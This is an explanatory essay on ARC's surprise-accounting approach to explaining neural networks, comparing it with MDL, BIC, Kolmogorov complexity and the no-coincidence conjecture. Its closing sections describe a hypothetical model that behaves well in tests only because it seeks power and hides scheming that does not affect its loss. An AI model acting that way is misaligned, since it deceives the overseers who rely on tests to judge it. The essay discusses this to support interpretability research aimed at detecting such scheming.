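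This is a problem for any search that accepts only immediate gains. Suppose a program adds one fact at a time, such as how a single pair of gates or connections matches up, and keeps each one only if the total falls. After adding the fact about the final OR gate, the program would stop at 107.25 bits. Every other fact adds 1 bit and saves none by itself, because the unknown gates and NOTs around it hide its effect on the output.

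The program would get past this point if it took larger steps in a better order. It could start with the facts that the last gates of the two halves are of opposite types and that their connections to the final gate match. One half then supplies TRUE with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. Both supply FALSE with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the total falls to 3 + 256 × log₂(16/13), or 79.69 bits.

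The program could then work back towards the inputs. Opposite gates turn a correlation of ρ between their inputs into −(1 − ρ)²/4, which is stronger than the ρ/2 for gates of unknown type. Adding the gates and connections one layer back lowers the total to 68.04 bits, and adding the next layer lowers it to 66.07. Adding the eight pairs of connections at the circuit's inputs then lowers it to 23. These are the same 23 bits of facts as in Hilton's explanation, but in this order every stage lowers the score. Whether the search succeeds therefore depends on which facts it considers together, although the order doesn't affect the final score.

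In 2024, ARC proposed finding explanations by gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces a score, which here would be the total surprise. For the Boolean circuit, the parameters would record whether each pair matches. For a realistic network, they might belong to a second model that describes the network's activations. Because gradient descent changes many parameters at once, it can combine facts that are useless on their own, but it still chooses each change for its immediate effect on the score.

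Hilton is optimistic because training also proceeds by small automatic improvements, so it seems possible to find explanations in a similar way. If a network's structure appears gradually, an explanation built during training might be able to absorb each part as it forms. The Boolean circuit didn't form gradually, because Hilton made its bottom half by negating the whole top half in one step. The stall at 107 bits may therefore reflect how he built the circuit more than any difficulty with trained networks. However, no one has yet shown that a trained network's explanation can be found this way.

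*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 post by a researcher who had left ARC, raises a different worry about searching piece by piece. As he understood the plan, the search would have limited computation and would find the easiest and most important parts of the explanation first. That requires a score that directs the search to the right parts. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting the two. Deriving both facts from gravity would make the explanation look better, but the search could use up its computation rediscovering physics the model never learned.

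In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher wrote that the plan no longer seems to need this kind of rationing. ARC now hopes for a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that accounts for all the structure the network acquires in training. The estimator would handle unimportant details without structure, and could use more computation on them when a question required it. Deciding in advance what to explain would then matter less. The difficulty would remain in the Boolean circuit, where every fact belongs in the explanation and most facts save no bits until others are included.

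### Where the fact to be explained comes from

You can confirm that the Boolean circuit always outputs TRUE by trying all 256 input combinations. For a large network, people usually have only a hypothesis, for example that the model will never do some harmful thing. A reader asked Hilton how surprise accounting could apply when nobody knows whether the statement to be explained is true.

Hilton's answer was to get the fact from sampling. If the model does nothing harmful in a very large number of random runs, we might believe that it does harm less than once in a million runs. We would then look for the explanation of that statement with the lowest total surprise, and use it to work out how likely harm is. That probability could be much lower than the samples alone could establish, or it could be higher.

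If sampling suggested only that the Boolean circuit's output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, Hilton thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one. At least 99% means at most two FALSEs among the 256 input combinations. The surprise of that observation is about 241 bits with no explanation, and knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total only to about 95 bits. Looking for a better explanation of the 99% figure could therefore lead to the 23-bit one, which shows that the output is TRUE on every input.

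This is consistent with the principle that a heuristic estimate should not generalise from sample runs. The samples determine what needs explaining and help to score the candidates, while the estimate comes from the structure of the model. However, the number of samples can change which explanation scores best. If we score the explanations on n sampled inputs, all of them TRUE, the final OR gate alone totals 1 + 0.415n bits, while the full explanation always totals 23. For n = 50, the OR gate has the lower total, at 21.75 bits. The full explanation has the lower total only from 54 inputs onwards. The 256 combinations provide a natural number of cases to count, but a network with real-valued inputs has no such number, and the formula doesn't supply one.

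Hilton also suggested starting with the model's average loss, which developers estimate during training anyway. Explaining this loss should require a rich account of the model's general behaviour. To study a rare failure, someone could then adjust that account to focus on the unusual inputs where the failure might occur, much as developers adapt a general model to a particular task. ARC has since studied such rare events directly, and Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals estimate their probabilities better than naive sampling does.

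Someone who looks for a fact to explain may also find one that has no explanation. Hilton points out that 10 bits can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no explanation. A fact chosen from many candidates therefore has to carry more bits of surprise than it took to choose it.

A surprising enough fact suggests that there is a reason for it, but not what the reason is or how far it extends. Hilton imagines finding that 11% of the first million decimal digits of π are 3s. If each digit had a 10% chance of being a 3, this would carry nearly 800 bits of surprise, too many to attribute to luck. Hilton would conclude only that the first million digits have an explanation, which might or might not apply to later digits, whereas simple extrapolation would predict too many 3s there as well.

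## How this differs from minimum description length and BIC

Like surprise accounting, the older method of minimum description length (MDL) adds two quantities measured in bits. Statisticians use MDL and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose between models of a dataset, and Hilton has likened total surprise to BIC. The formulas are similar but are used to answer different questions, and a regularity that shortens the description under MDL can increase an explanation's total surprise.

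### A cost for the model and a cost for the misfit

The idea behind MDL is that any regularity in a dataset allows a shorter description of it. Jorma Rissanen developed the method in a series of papers from 1978 onwards. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its simplest version as a two-part code. To describe data D, you first write down a hypothesis H, and then write down the data with the help of H. The best hypothesis minimises

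L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed for the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed for the data once the hypothesis is known. If H gives the data a probability P(D | H), the second part is log₂(1/P(D | H)), which is the surprise of the data to someone who believes H.

One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits in which 0s are about four times as common as 1s. Copying it out takes 10,000 bits. You can shorten this by first stating how many 1s there are, which takes 13.3 bits because there are 10,001 possible counts. If exactly a fifth of the digits are 1s, each 1 then takes log₂5, or 2.32 bits, and each 0 takes 0.32. The digits take 7,219 bits, and adding the count brings the total to about 7,233.

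Counting the bits needed to describe the hypothesis discourages overfitting. A complicated enough polynomial can pass exactly through any set of data points, fitting even their random errors, but its coefficients take more bits to write down than those of a simpler curve that narrowly misses the points.

BIC replaces the description of the hypothesis with a fixed charge for each parameter:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

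Here k is the number of free parameters in the model, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability the model gives to the data at its best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) derives the criterion from Bayesian statistics by keeping only the terms that matter most for large samples. Those terms don't depend on which parameter values seemed likely beforehand.

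Halving the BIC and switching to base-2 logarithms gives a score in bits:

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L).

Rissanen arrived at the same expression in 1978 by looking for the shortest two-part code. Because n observations usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, stating it more precisely would waste bits. Choosing among the roughly √n distinguishable values takes log₂√n bits, which is half of log₂ n. For the string of 10,000 digits, this reduces the number of bits needed to state the proportion of 1s from 13.3 to about 6.6.

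Grünwald warns against treating BIC and MDL as the same method. BIC approximates MDL when the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, but it ignores how the parameters enter the formula. He cites an experiment with two laws from psychology that relate the intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. One is a power law and the other is logarithmic, and each has two parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from the logarithmic law, and the power law fitted better in 67% of them. BIC penalizes both laws equally, so it would pick the wrong law in those samples. Later versions of MDL penalize the power law more because it can fit a wider range of patterns.

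All three scores have the same form, with the BIC in the table halved and converted to bits:

| Score | Cost of the account | Cost of what it leaves over | What varies | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | L(H) | log₂(1/P(D given H)) | The model | The dataset |
| BIC | (k/2) log₂ n | log₂(1/L) | The model | The dataset |
| Total surprise | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour given the explanation | The explanation | The model |

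Surprise accounting and MDL also share a weakness. Under MDL, a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the code has to be fixed in advance because someone who designs it after seeing the data can shrink any dataset to a single symbol. Surprise accounting likewise depends on the probabilities someone assigns to a model's features before looking at the model.

### The outputs, the circuit and the explanation

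Hilton replied to the reader that MDL and surprise accounting share a motivation but apply to different problems. MDL and BIC choose a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a model that someone has already supplied. His example was the Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE. If the dataset is the 256 pairs (input, TRUE), MDL would replace the circuit with one that ignores its input and outputs TRUE, or with something like "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)" if only AND, OR and NOT gates are allowed.

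Hilton gave no figures for this comparison, but they can be calculated. A simple model treats each output as the toss of a coin with an unknown probability of TRUE. It has one free parameter, so its BIC penalty is ½ log₂256, or 4 bits. The best-fitting probability is 1, which leaves no surprise in the data, so the total is also 4 bits.

That figure is rough, because the derivation of BIC assumes that the best-fitting value is away from the ends of its range, and here it is at one end. We can calculate the figure exactly if we assume that every probability of TRUE between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The chance of 256 TRUEs in a row is then 1/257, so describing them takes log₂257 bits, or about 8. The circuit "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)" takes about the same number, 9 bits: 1 for its gate, 2 for its two possible NOTs, and 6 to specify which of the eight inputs feeds each of its two connections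 (3 bits per connection).

The circuit we were given takes far more bits to describe. Even if its layout is already known, listing its gates and NOTs takes 45 bits. It predicts the outputs no better than the alternatives, so anyone using MDL would discard it. This is the right decision for someone who only wants to summarise the outputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why this circuit always outputs TRUE, because the replacement has none of its gates.

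The complete explanation contains 23 of the 45 bits needed to specify a circuit with this layout and leaves the other 22 free. It requires matching gates in the two halves to be of opposite types, but either half can have the AND. If we swap the two gates, the output is still always TRUE, for the same reason. There are seven such pairs of gates and 15 similar pairs of connections, and each pair leaves one free choice. The explanation therefore applies to 2²² circuits, or about 4.2 million, out of the 2⁴⁵ with this layout. That is one in 2²³, which is why the explanation contains 23 bits.

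### Treating the circuit itself as data

Someone could object that we gave MDL the wrong dataset. We could apply it to the 45 bits that specify the circuit instead of the 256 outputs. The rule that one half is the negation of the other would then be a good hypothesis. Given the rule, we only need to write down the 22 free choices, which saves 23 bits minus the bits needed to state the rule.

The same 23 bits thus shorten the description in compression but add to the total surprise in surprise accounting. Both methods measure how unusual the pattern is, but surprise accounting also tests whether the pattern was worth noticing. The pattern in the Boolean circuit was worth noticing because it removed all 256 bits of surprise from the behaviour.

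The two methods give different results for patterns that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose all seven gates in the top half happened to be ANDs. This has a probability of 1/128, so pointing it out would shorten the description of the circuit by nearly 7 bits. But it would add 7 bits to the surprise of the explanation without making the output any less surprising to someone who already had the complete explanation, so the total surprise would rise from 23 bits to 30. A perfect compressor would report every regularity in a network's weights, whereas a good explanation under surprise accounting leaves out those that don't help explain the behaviour.

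### Does pointing at a gate cost bits?

Another reader questioned the first step of Hilton's example, which counts 1 bit for noticing that the final gate is an OR. The reader thought that specifying which gate is an OR should add bits too. With 15 gates, specifying one takes log₂15, or about 3.9 bits. Hilton replied by pointing to his assumption that AND and OR were equally likely. This assumption justifies counting 1 bit for the gate's type, but it doesn't justify leaving out the bits needed to specify the gate.

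The reader is right under MDL, because a description must let someone else reconstruct the data and so has to specify which gate is an OR. Surprise accounting doesn't require this reconstruction. It measures how improbable a finding was, and it isn't improbable for a gate to be named "gate 15".

One might still worry that free pointing lets people search a large network for lucky coincidences and cite only the helpful ones. A short argument shows when this is harmless. Let A be a finding and B the behaviour. If the probabilities are exact, the total surprise is

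log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B | A)) = log₂(1/P(A and B)).

The probability that a finding and the behaviour both occur can't exceed P(B), the probability of the behaviour. So whichever finding someone chooses, and however many gates they inspect, this total is never lower than log₂(1/P(B)), the surprise that the behaviour would have if we could calculate its probability exactly.

But in practice P(B | A) is a heuristic estimate that presumes independence, so someone who searched through enough findings could pick one for which the estimate happened to be too high. A penalty for singling out a particular finding would be a reasonable safeguard against this. Hilton's final explanation hardly needs such a penalty, because its rules cover every gate in the circuit rather than just a few.

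### Kolmogorov complexity

A third reader compared the method with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Hilton had suggested starting with an explanation of a model's average loss and adapting it to explain a rare failure. The reader proposed that this adaptation would add the complexity of the second explanation given the first.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does this when given y as input. A string of 10,000 zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical string of 10,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, because no program does much better than copying it out. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant number of bits, which doesn't matter for a very long string but can exceed the complexity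 of a short one. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, so practical versions of MDL use less expressive codes.

The reader's comparison fits one aspect of surprise accounting. If a general explanation has already accounted for a feature of the network, an explanation of a rare failure can use that feature without adding more bits for it. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit how long a program can run, which makes it a poor measure of what we don't understand about a given model. For example, a short program can print the Boolean circuit's 256 outputs by running the circuit on every input. The same program works for any other circuit, however obscure, so the outputs always have low complexity conditional on the circuit. In surprise accounting, by contrast, each of those runs adds a bit until someone explains why the circuit outputs TRUE.

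Unlimited running time causes a similar problem when we compress the circuit itself. A program could list every circuit with the same layout that always outputs TRUE and pick out ours by its position in the list. That position takes fewer than 45 bits to write, because most circuits aren't on the list, so this shortens the circuit's description. But it doesn't explain why the output is always TRUE. The program also has to test 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) circuits, whereas one that uses the rule about negated halves can write out the circuit immediately.

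### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't distinguish between structure and randomness, since a string of coin tosses has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length. Sophistication is a related measure that tries to count only the structure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version of the definition:

nsoph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) for which K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c.

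S is a set of strings that contains x, |S| is the number of strings in it, and c is a small allowance. The condition means that x is a typical member of S: once you know S, no way of identifying x is much shorter than giving its position in a list of the members. The description of S contains the structure in x, and the position is noise.

A string of coin tosses has low sophistication because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and that set is easy to describe. A string of zeros also has low sophistication, because the set containing only that string is easy to describe. For the Boolean circuit, a natural choice of S is the set of 4.2 million circuits that fit the explanation. The rule about negated halves describes the set, and the 22 free choices specify which circuit in the set it is.

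This is only an illustration, because in most programming languages the rule would take more than the 23 bits it saves. With more inputs, the rule would soon save more bits than it takes. The same design with 1,024 inputs would have 3,071 bits of matching gates and connections, and the rule would be hardly any longer.

In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, an ARC researcher suggested using ideas of this kind to give an estimator information about a network's structure. ARC has methods that work well for typical networks with random weights, but a trained network is not typical. Sophistication offers a way round this by treating an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution. If someone could describe that distribution, the estimator could use it in place of the one for random weights.

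The definitions above allow unlimited running time, which is again an obstacle. The overview uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all of its weights, so AlphaZero has low complexity and low sophistication by these definitions. But this program is of little use for understanding how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because running it means repeating the whole training process.

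Finzi and colleagues use the same example to argue that any useful measure of structure must limit computation. They consider only programs P that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. This is a two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of the best program the "epiplexity" of the data, and the remaining bits its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can find, and the entropy is what looks random to that observer.

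A pseudorandom number generator shows how much the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Measured without a time limit, the string contains only about k bits of information. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can distinguish its output from real coin tosses, so the time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. This agrees with ARC's view of circuits that compute cryptographic hash functions.

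MDL uses the two-part sum to select a model for a fixed dataset. Finzi and colleagues instead fix the amount of computation and use the sum to compare datasets, looking for those from which a network can learn the most structure. So you can't tell from the formula alone what a score of this kind evaluates.

For AlphaZero, the ARC overview proposes a series of descriptions instead of a single one. The series would start with the short program that repeats the training, then move to a longer but faster program, and then to one that is longer and faster still. Together they might give an estimator the information it needs about the weights. The proposal would also fit ARC's plan to record structure as training adds it, since a record of training describes how the weights came about.

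The overview presents this as a best guess and calls many of the ideas half-baked. ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and the overview says that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign. The example of the seven AND gates also suggests that even a perfect description of the weights would contain many patterns that don't affect the behaviour in question, so the estimator would have to identify the ones that do.

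### Choosing an explanation by its description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied MDL directly to explanations, using it to choose between sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name. They usually try to keep the number of active features low, because a short list seems easier to interpret.

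Ayonrinde and colleagues think that this goes wrong if taken to extremes. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text would need only one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing. They propose minimising the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. Ignoring how often each feature occurs, this is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits used for the strength of each one, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. For one published autoencoder for GPT-2, L₀ is 65, B is 7 and D is 25,000, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

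They give a figure of 13,993 bits for the dictionary with an entry for every text, which seems to be a mistake. Naming one of the possible texts of 128 tokens takes 1,999 bits, and they appear to have multiplied this by 7 where their formula adds 7. The correct total is 2,006 bits, still more than the autoencoder needs. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

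None of these totals includes the dictionary. The recipient needs it only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the number of tokens grows. For the autoencoder, the dictionary has 25,000 × 768 entries, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. At 3,971 bits saved per token, the savings would exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens.

Minimising bits can also select a different set of features from minimising the number of active features. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present half the time, independently. We could give the autoencoder one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry dictionary has fewer active entries on average, 0.75 instead of 1. But specifying which entries are active takes 2.43 bits instead of 2, so MDL selects the two-entry dictionary. If A and B always occurred together, a single entry for "both"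 would take 1 bit instead of 2, so MDL would select that.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders that reconstructed the images about equally well. Autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments and dots, and those with very few learned almost whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits. This is encouraging, but whether strokes are the best explanation is a matter of judgement. Besides brevity, the researchers require that people be able to understand each feature separately, since a very compact code could be impossible to read.

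They use this method to select an autoencoder, and they acknowledge that it chooses one model from a collection. The dataset consists of images or GPT-2's activations. This is therefore ordinary MDL, even though its purpose is to explain a network. GPT-2 stays fixed, as in surprise accounting, but the score includes neither its weights nor its probability of answering correctly. An autoencoder could give a very short description of the activations and still leave GPT-2's accuracy as surprising as before.

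Ayonrinde and colleagues offer one link to behaviour. A researcher can limit how much GPT-2's loss changes when reconstructed activations replace the originals, instead of limiting the reconstruction error. This ensures that the features preserve what GPT-2 needs for its predictions. But the researcher has to run GPT-2 to measure the loss, as in the intervention tests, so the method doesn't explain why the loss has the value it does.

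## When an explanation is complete

A lower total surprise is better, but the total alone doesn't show whether to look for a better explanation. The 23-bit explanation of the Boolean circuit might be the best possible, or there might be a 12-bit one. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC calls an explanation a "full understanding" if its total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the model.

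### Surprise that selection accounts for

Suppose someone posts a video of a coin landing heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, so the video carries 20 bits of surprise, and viewers may suspect a trick. If the person filmed about a million (2²⁰) attempts and posted the best one, there is nothing left to explain, because picking the best of that many attempts takes 20 bits of optimisation. If the person made only 16 attempts, selection accounts for 4 bits, and the other 16 bits need another explanation, such as a coin with two heads.

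The argument for models starts with a reference class, which is a set of models with a probability for each. Suppose a random draw from this class shows the behaviour B with probability P(B). Drawing until a model shows B takes about 1/P(B) draws, so the selection takes b = log₂(1/P(B)) bits. No explanation can have a total lower than b when the probabilities are exact, so a higher total includes coincidences that selection doesn't account for.

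In practice the probabilities are heuristic estimates, so meeting the criterion gives a reason to stop looking for a better explanation but doesn't prove that none exists. The number of bits of optimisation a trained network received is also hard to estimate, because gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random, and the fraction of random weight settings that would do as well is usually far too small to measure by sampling.

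### Memorised answers and hash functions

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 yes-or-no answers, each chosen by a coin toss. Guessing would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so training supplied about 1,000 bits of optimisation. Suppose the explanation is a lookup table read from the weights. Each of its 1,000 answers had a 1/2 chance of being right, so the table adds 1,000 bits of surprise and leaves none in the behaviour. The total surprise matches the optimisation, so the explanation counts as complete.

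If the questions had asked whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is even, the table would still be 1,000 bits long. But a network can answer them all correctly by reading the last digit. If one random network in 2⁵⁰ did that, selection would account for at most 50 bits, and the table would be at least 950 bits too long.

For the coin-toss answers, saying nothing about the network also leaves a total of 1,000 bits. By this criterion, someone who has never seen the weights therefore understands the behaviour as fully as someone who has extracted the table. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the network's success needs a further reason, but an engineer who wants to change one stored answer needs to know where the network stores it.

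The same conclusion holds for hash functions. Suppose an engineer generates circuits that scramble their inputs as a hash function does, until one outputs 20 zeros when every input is FALSE. The best we can do is treat the output as random, which leaves 20 bits of surprise. If the engineer tried about a million circuits, the search accounts for all 20 bits. If the first circuit produced the zeros, the design probably has a flaw.

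### One Boolean circuit with two possible histories

Hilton built the Boolean circuit by choosing the top half's 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs at random, copying and negating that half, and joining the two halves with an OR. Copying determined the bottom half's 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs, which accounts for 21 bits. The final OR accounts for 1 more bit and the matching connections into it for another, for a total of 23. Hilton's explanation has the same total, so he concluded that no further structure remained to be found unless the construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern had arisen by chance.

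The construction was redundant. De Morgan's laws let us move every NOT back to the circuit's inputs, turning some ANDs into ORs and vice versa. This works on any circuit, so it adds no surprise under ARC's rule for exact rewritings. The explanation now needs 8 bits for the pairs of connections at the inputs, 7 for the pairs of gates and 1 for the final OR, for a total of 16.

We can also calculate how often a random circuit with this layout always outputs TRUE, which Hilton didn't do. After the rewriting, each gate is still equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each input connection has a NOT with probability 1/2. Take a part of the top half with k layers of gates and the corresponding part of the bottom half. Let p_k be the probability that, whatever the inputs, at least one of the two parts is TRUE.

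With no gates, the two parts are connections from the same input, and one of them is always TRUE only if exactly one has a NOT. So p₀ = 1/2. Adding a layer gives three cases:

- **Two ANDs (probability 1/4).** This never works. Each AND combines two smaller parts that read different inputs, so we can make one AND FALSE through its first part and the other FALSE through its second.
- **An AND and an OR (probability 1/2).** This works only if both pairs of smaller parts work, which has probability p_k².
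- **Two ORs (probability 1/4).** This works if at least one pair of smaller parts works, which has probability 2p_k − p_k².

Adding these up gives

p_(k+1) = p_k(p_k + 2)/4.

The formula gives p₁ = 5/16. Listing the cases confirms this, since two gates that read the same two inputs can have 64 combinations of types and NOTs, and 20 of them work. After three layers, p₃ is about 0.098. The final gate must also be an OR, which halves the probability, so about 4.9% of circuits with this layout always output TRUE. This behaviour therefore has only 4.3 bits of surprise.

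The three cases also show how to shorten the explanation again. If every pair of input connections works, two ORs do as well as an AND and an OR, so we only need to say that no pair consists of two ANDs. Each of the seven pairs meets this condition with probability 3/4, which adds 0.415 bits per pair. With 8 bits for the input connections and 1 for the final OR, the total is 11.9 bits. So an explanation that matched the bits of optimisation was not the best one.

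Suppose Hilton had instead drawn random circuits until one always output TRUE, and had happened to draw this one. That would take about 20 draws, or 4.3 bits of optimisation, so neither the 23-bit nor the 11.9-bit explanation would count as full understanding, even though the gates and the reason the output is always TRUE would be the same.

A standard that depends on history has some merit. We judge the coin video by its history, and history matters for this circuit too. About 1.7 trillion circuits with this layout always output TRUE, but only 4.2 million of them have Hilton's pattern of negated halves. A search for any circuit that always outputs TRUE would find this pattern about once in 400,000 successes, so the pattern is good evidence that someone put it there.

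But the original question was why these particular gates give this output, regardless of how the circuit was found. Someone who knows only the one-in-20 figure has a total of 4.3 bits, because the 256 bits came from treating the outputs as separate coin tosses. If the circuit was found by random search, then by the comparison with optimisation that person would count as fully understanding it without looking at any of the gates. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop looking for reasons than for judging whether someone understands the mechanism.

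The result also depends on Hilton's somewhat arbitrary choice of reference class. If the gates could also have been XORs, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, his 23-bit explanation would total about 32 bits. He hopes to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones with no precise probabilities, but says the problem remains unsolved. A trained network has one fairly natural reference class, the distribution from which its developers drew the starting weights, but choosing it still doesn't determine how many bits training added.

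### Whether there is always a reason

The criterion is useful only if any surprise that selection can't explain has another reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that are one less than a multiple of 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that are one more than such a multiple. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

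ARC's belief that networks can be explained rests partly on this principle, and Neyman stated a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that reads and returns strings of 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a program V, which runs in polynomial time on a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

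- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size. The advice string serves as an explanation, and V checks it.

To see how rare the property should be, take n = 20. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about a million such outputs, and the probability of none is about e^(−2²⁰), which is 1.5 million bits of surprise. A circuit of the size Neyman suggests takes only about 231,000 bits to write down, so even someone who searched every circuit of that size shouldn't expect to find the property by luck. Hilton explains that the property was chosen to ensure this. Yet some circuits have it for an obvious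 reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

An earlier version used ordinary circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because, in some natural distributions, most random circuits give the same output on every input. This is consistent with the 4.3-bit figure for Hilton's layout. A verifier could also have ignored the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs.

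The 99% threshold matters because the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit without the property. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever no counterexample exists, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. The threshold lets V accept a circuit that lacks the property but looks structured, for example because it has an unusual mix of gates. This leniency also means that the advice might not describe any structure we would recognise as a reason. Nor does the conjecture imply that anyone could find the advice efficiently.

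There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small reversible circuits with the property, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. Nobody knows whether that holds for large circuits, and many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that many mathematical facts have no reason shorter than "we checked". ARC replied that such facts are usually not very surprising. For instance, it isn't surprising that some program stops after exactly 100 steps, because there are so many programs. This answers the commenter's examples, but it doesn't rule out an extremely surprising fact that has no reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so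 disproving one of those versions would count against the original.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) extend the idea to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, like those of random reversible circuits. They found that wide networks with random weights have this property exactly when the nonlinear function in each neuron averages zero on bell-curve inputs. ReLU's average is above zero because its output is never negative. Two unrelated inputs to a ReLU network have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, the correlation shrinks towards 0. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output has the same effect.

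Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is that, for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, there is a verifier for the property that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives n negative outputs. This seems to contain a mistake. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives n negative outputs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect one on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, the probability of none is about 37%. A verifier that accepts all of those networks can't reject 99% of random ones. Looking at only half of the outputs would make the property rare enough. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think if ARC's version is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

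### Reasons hidden in the finished weights

Even if a good explanation exists, it may be impossible to find by studying the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. ARC accepts that analysing the weights of a network obfuscated in this way would be hopeless.

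This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture. The advice string for an obfuscated circuit could contain the original circuit, an explanation of it, and the random choices made during the obfuscation. A verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the obfuscated circuit. But only someone who had seen the obfuscation could supply that advice.

ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure during training. If a model learned a chemical fact that no person knows, the record would include it, and an estimate of the harm the model might do could account for it. The record might also show how much optimisation the model received, which the finished weights don't show.

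However, the plan requires access to training from the beginning. The researcher who had left ARC pointed out that a company might keep adapting a model it trained years earlier. He believed ARC considered this a potentially fatal problem and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Facts that come from the data

His main objection was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a presidential election and everything that led to it. The weights record that the two words go together but not why, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact about the training data.

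It is hard to decide which other facts to accept in this way. A model might behave well in tests only because it seeks power and has worked out that good behaviour there will help it get some. Accepting the good behaviour as another regularity from the training data would leave out this kind of reasoning, which ARC wants an explanation to reveal.

Comparing total surprise with optimisation doesn't settle whether an explanation is complete, because the comparison can show that a behaviour needs no further reason without identifying the mechanism we wanted to know. Training selected for "Obama" after "Barack", so selection accounts for that success. If training also selected for good behaviour in tests, selection accounts for that behaviour too, whether the model is honest or pretending.

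In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one ARC researcher replied that an explanation would probably be a model of the network's activations, and would learn facts such as "Obama" after "Barack" just as the network did. Someone else argued that gradient descent already sorts facts into those it memorises and those it derives from something more general, so a scoring rule that closely followed training could sort them in the same way. The first researcher was not convinced. He wrote that training only has to reduce the loss, whereas the explanation must also reveal scheming that doesn't affect the loss.

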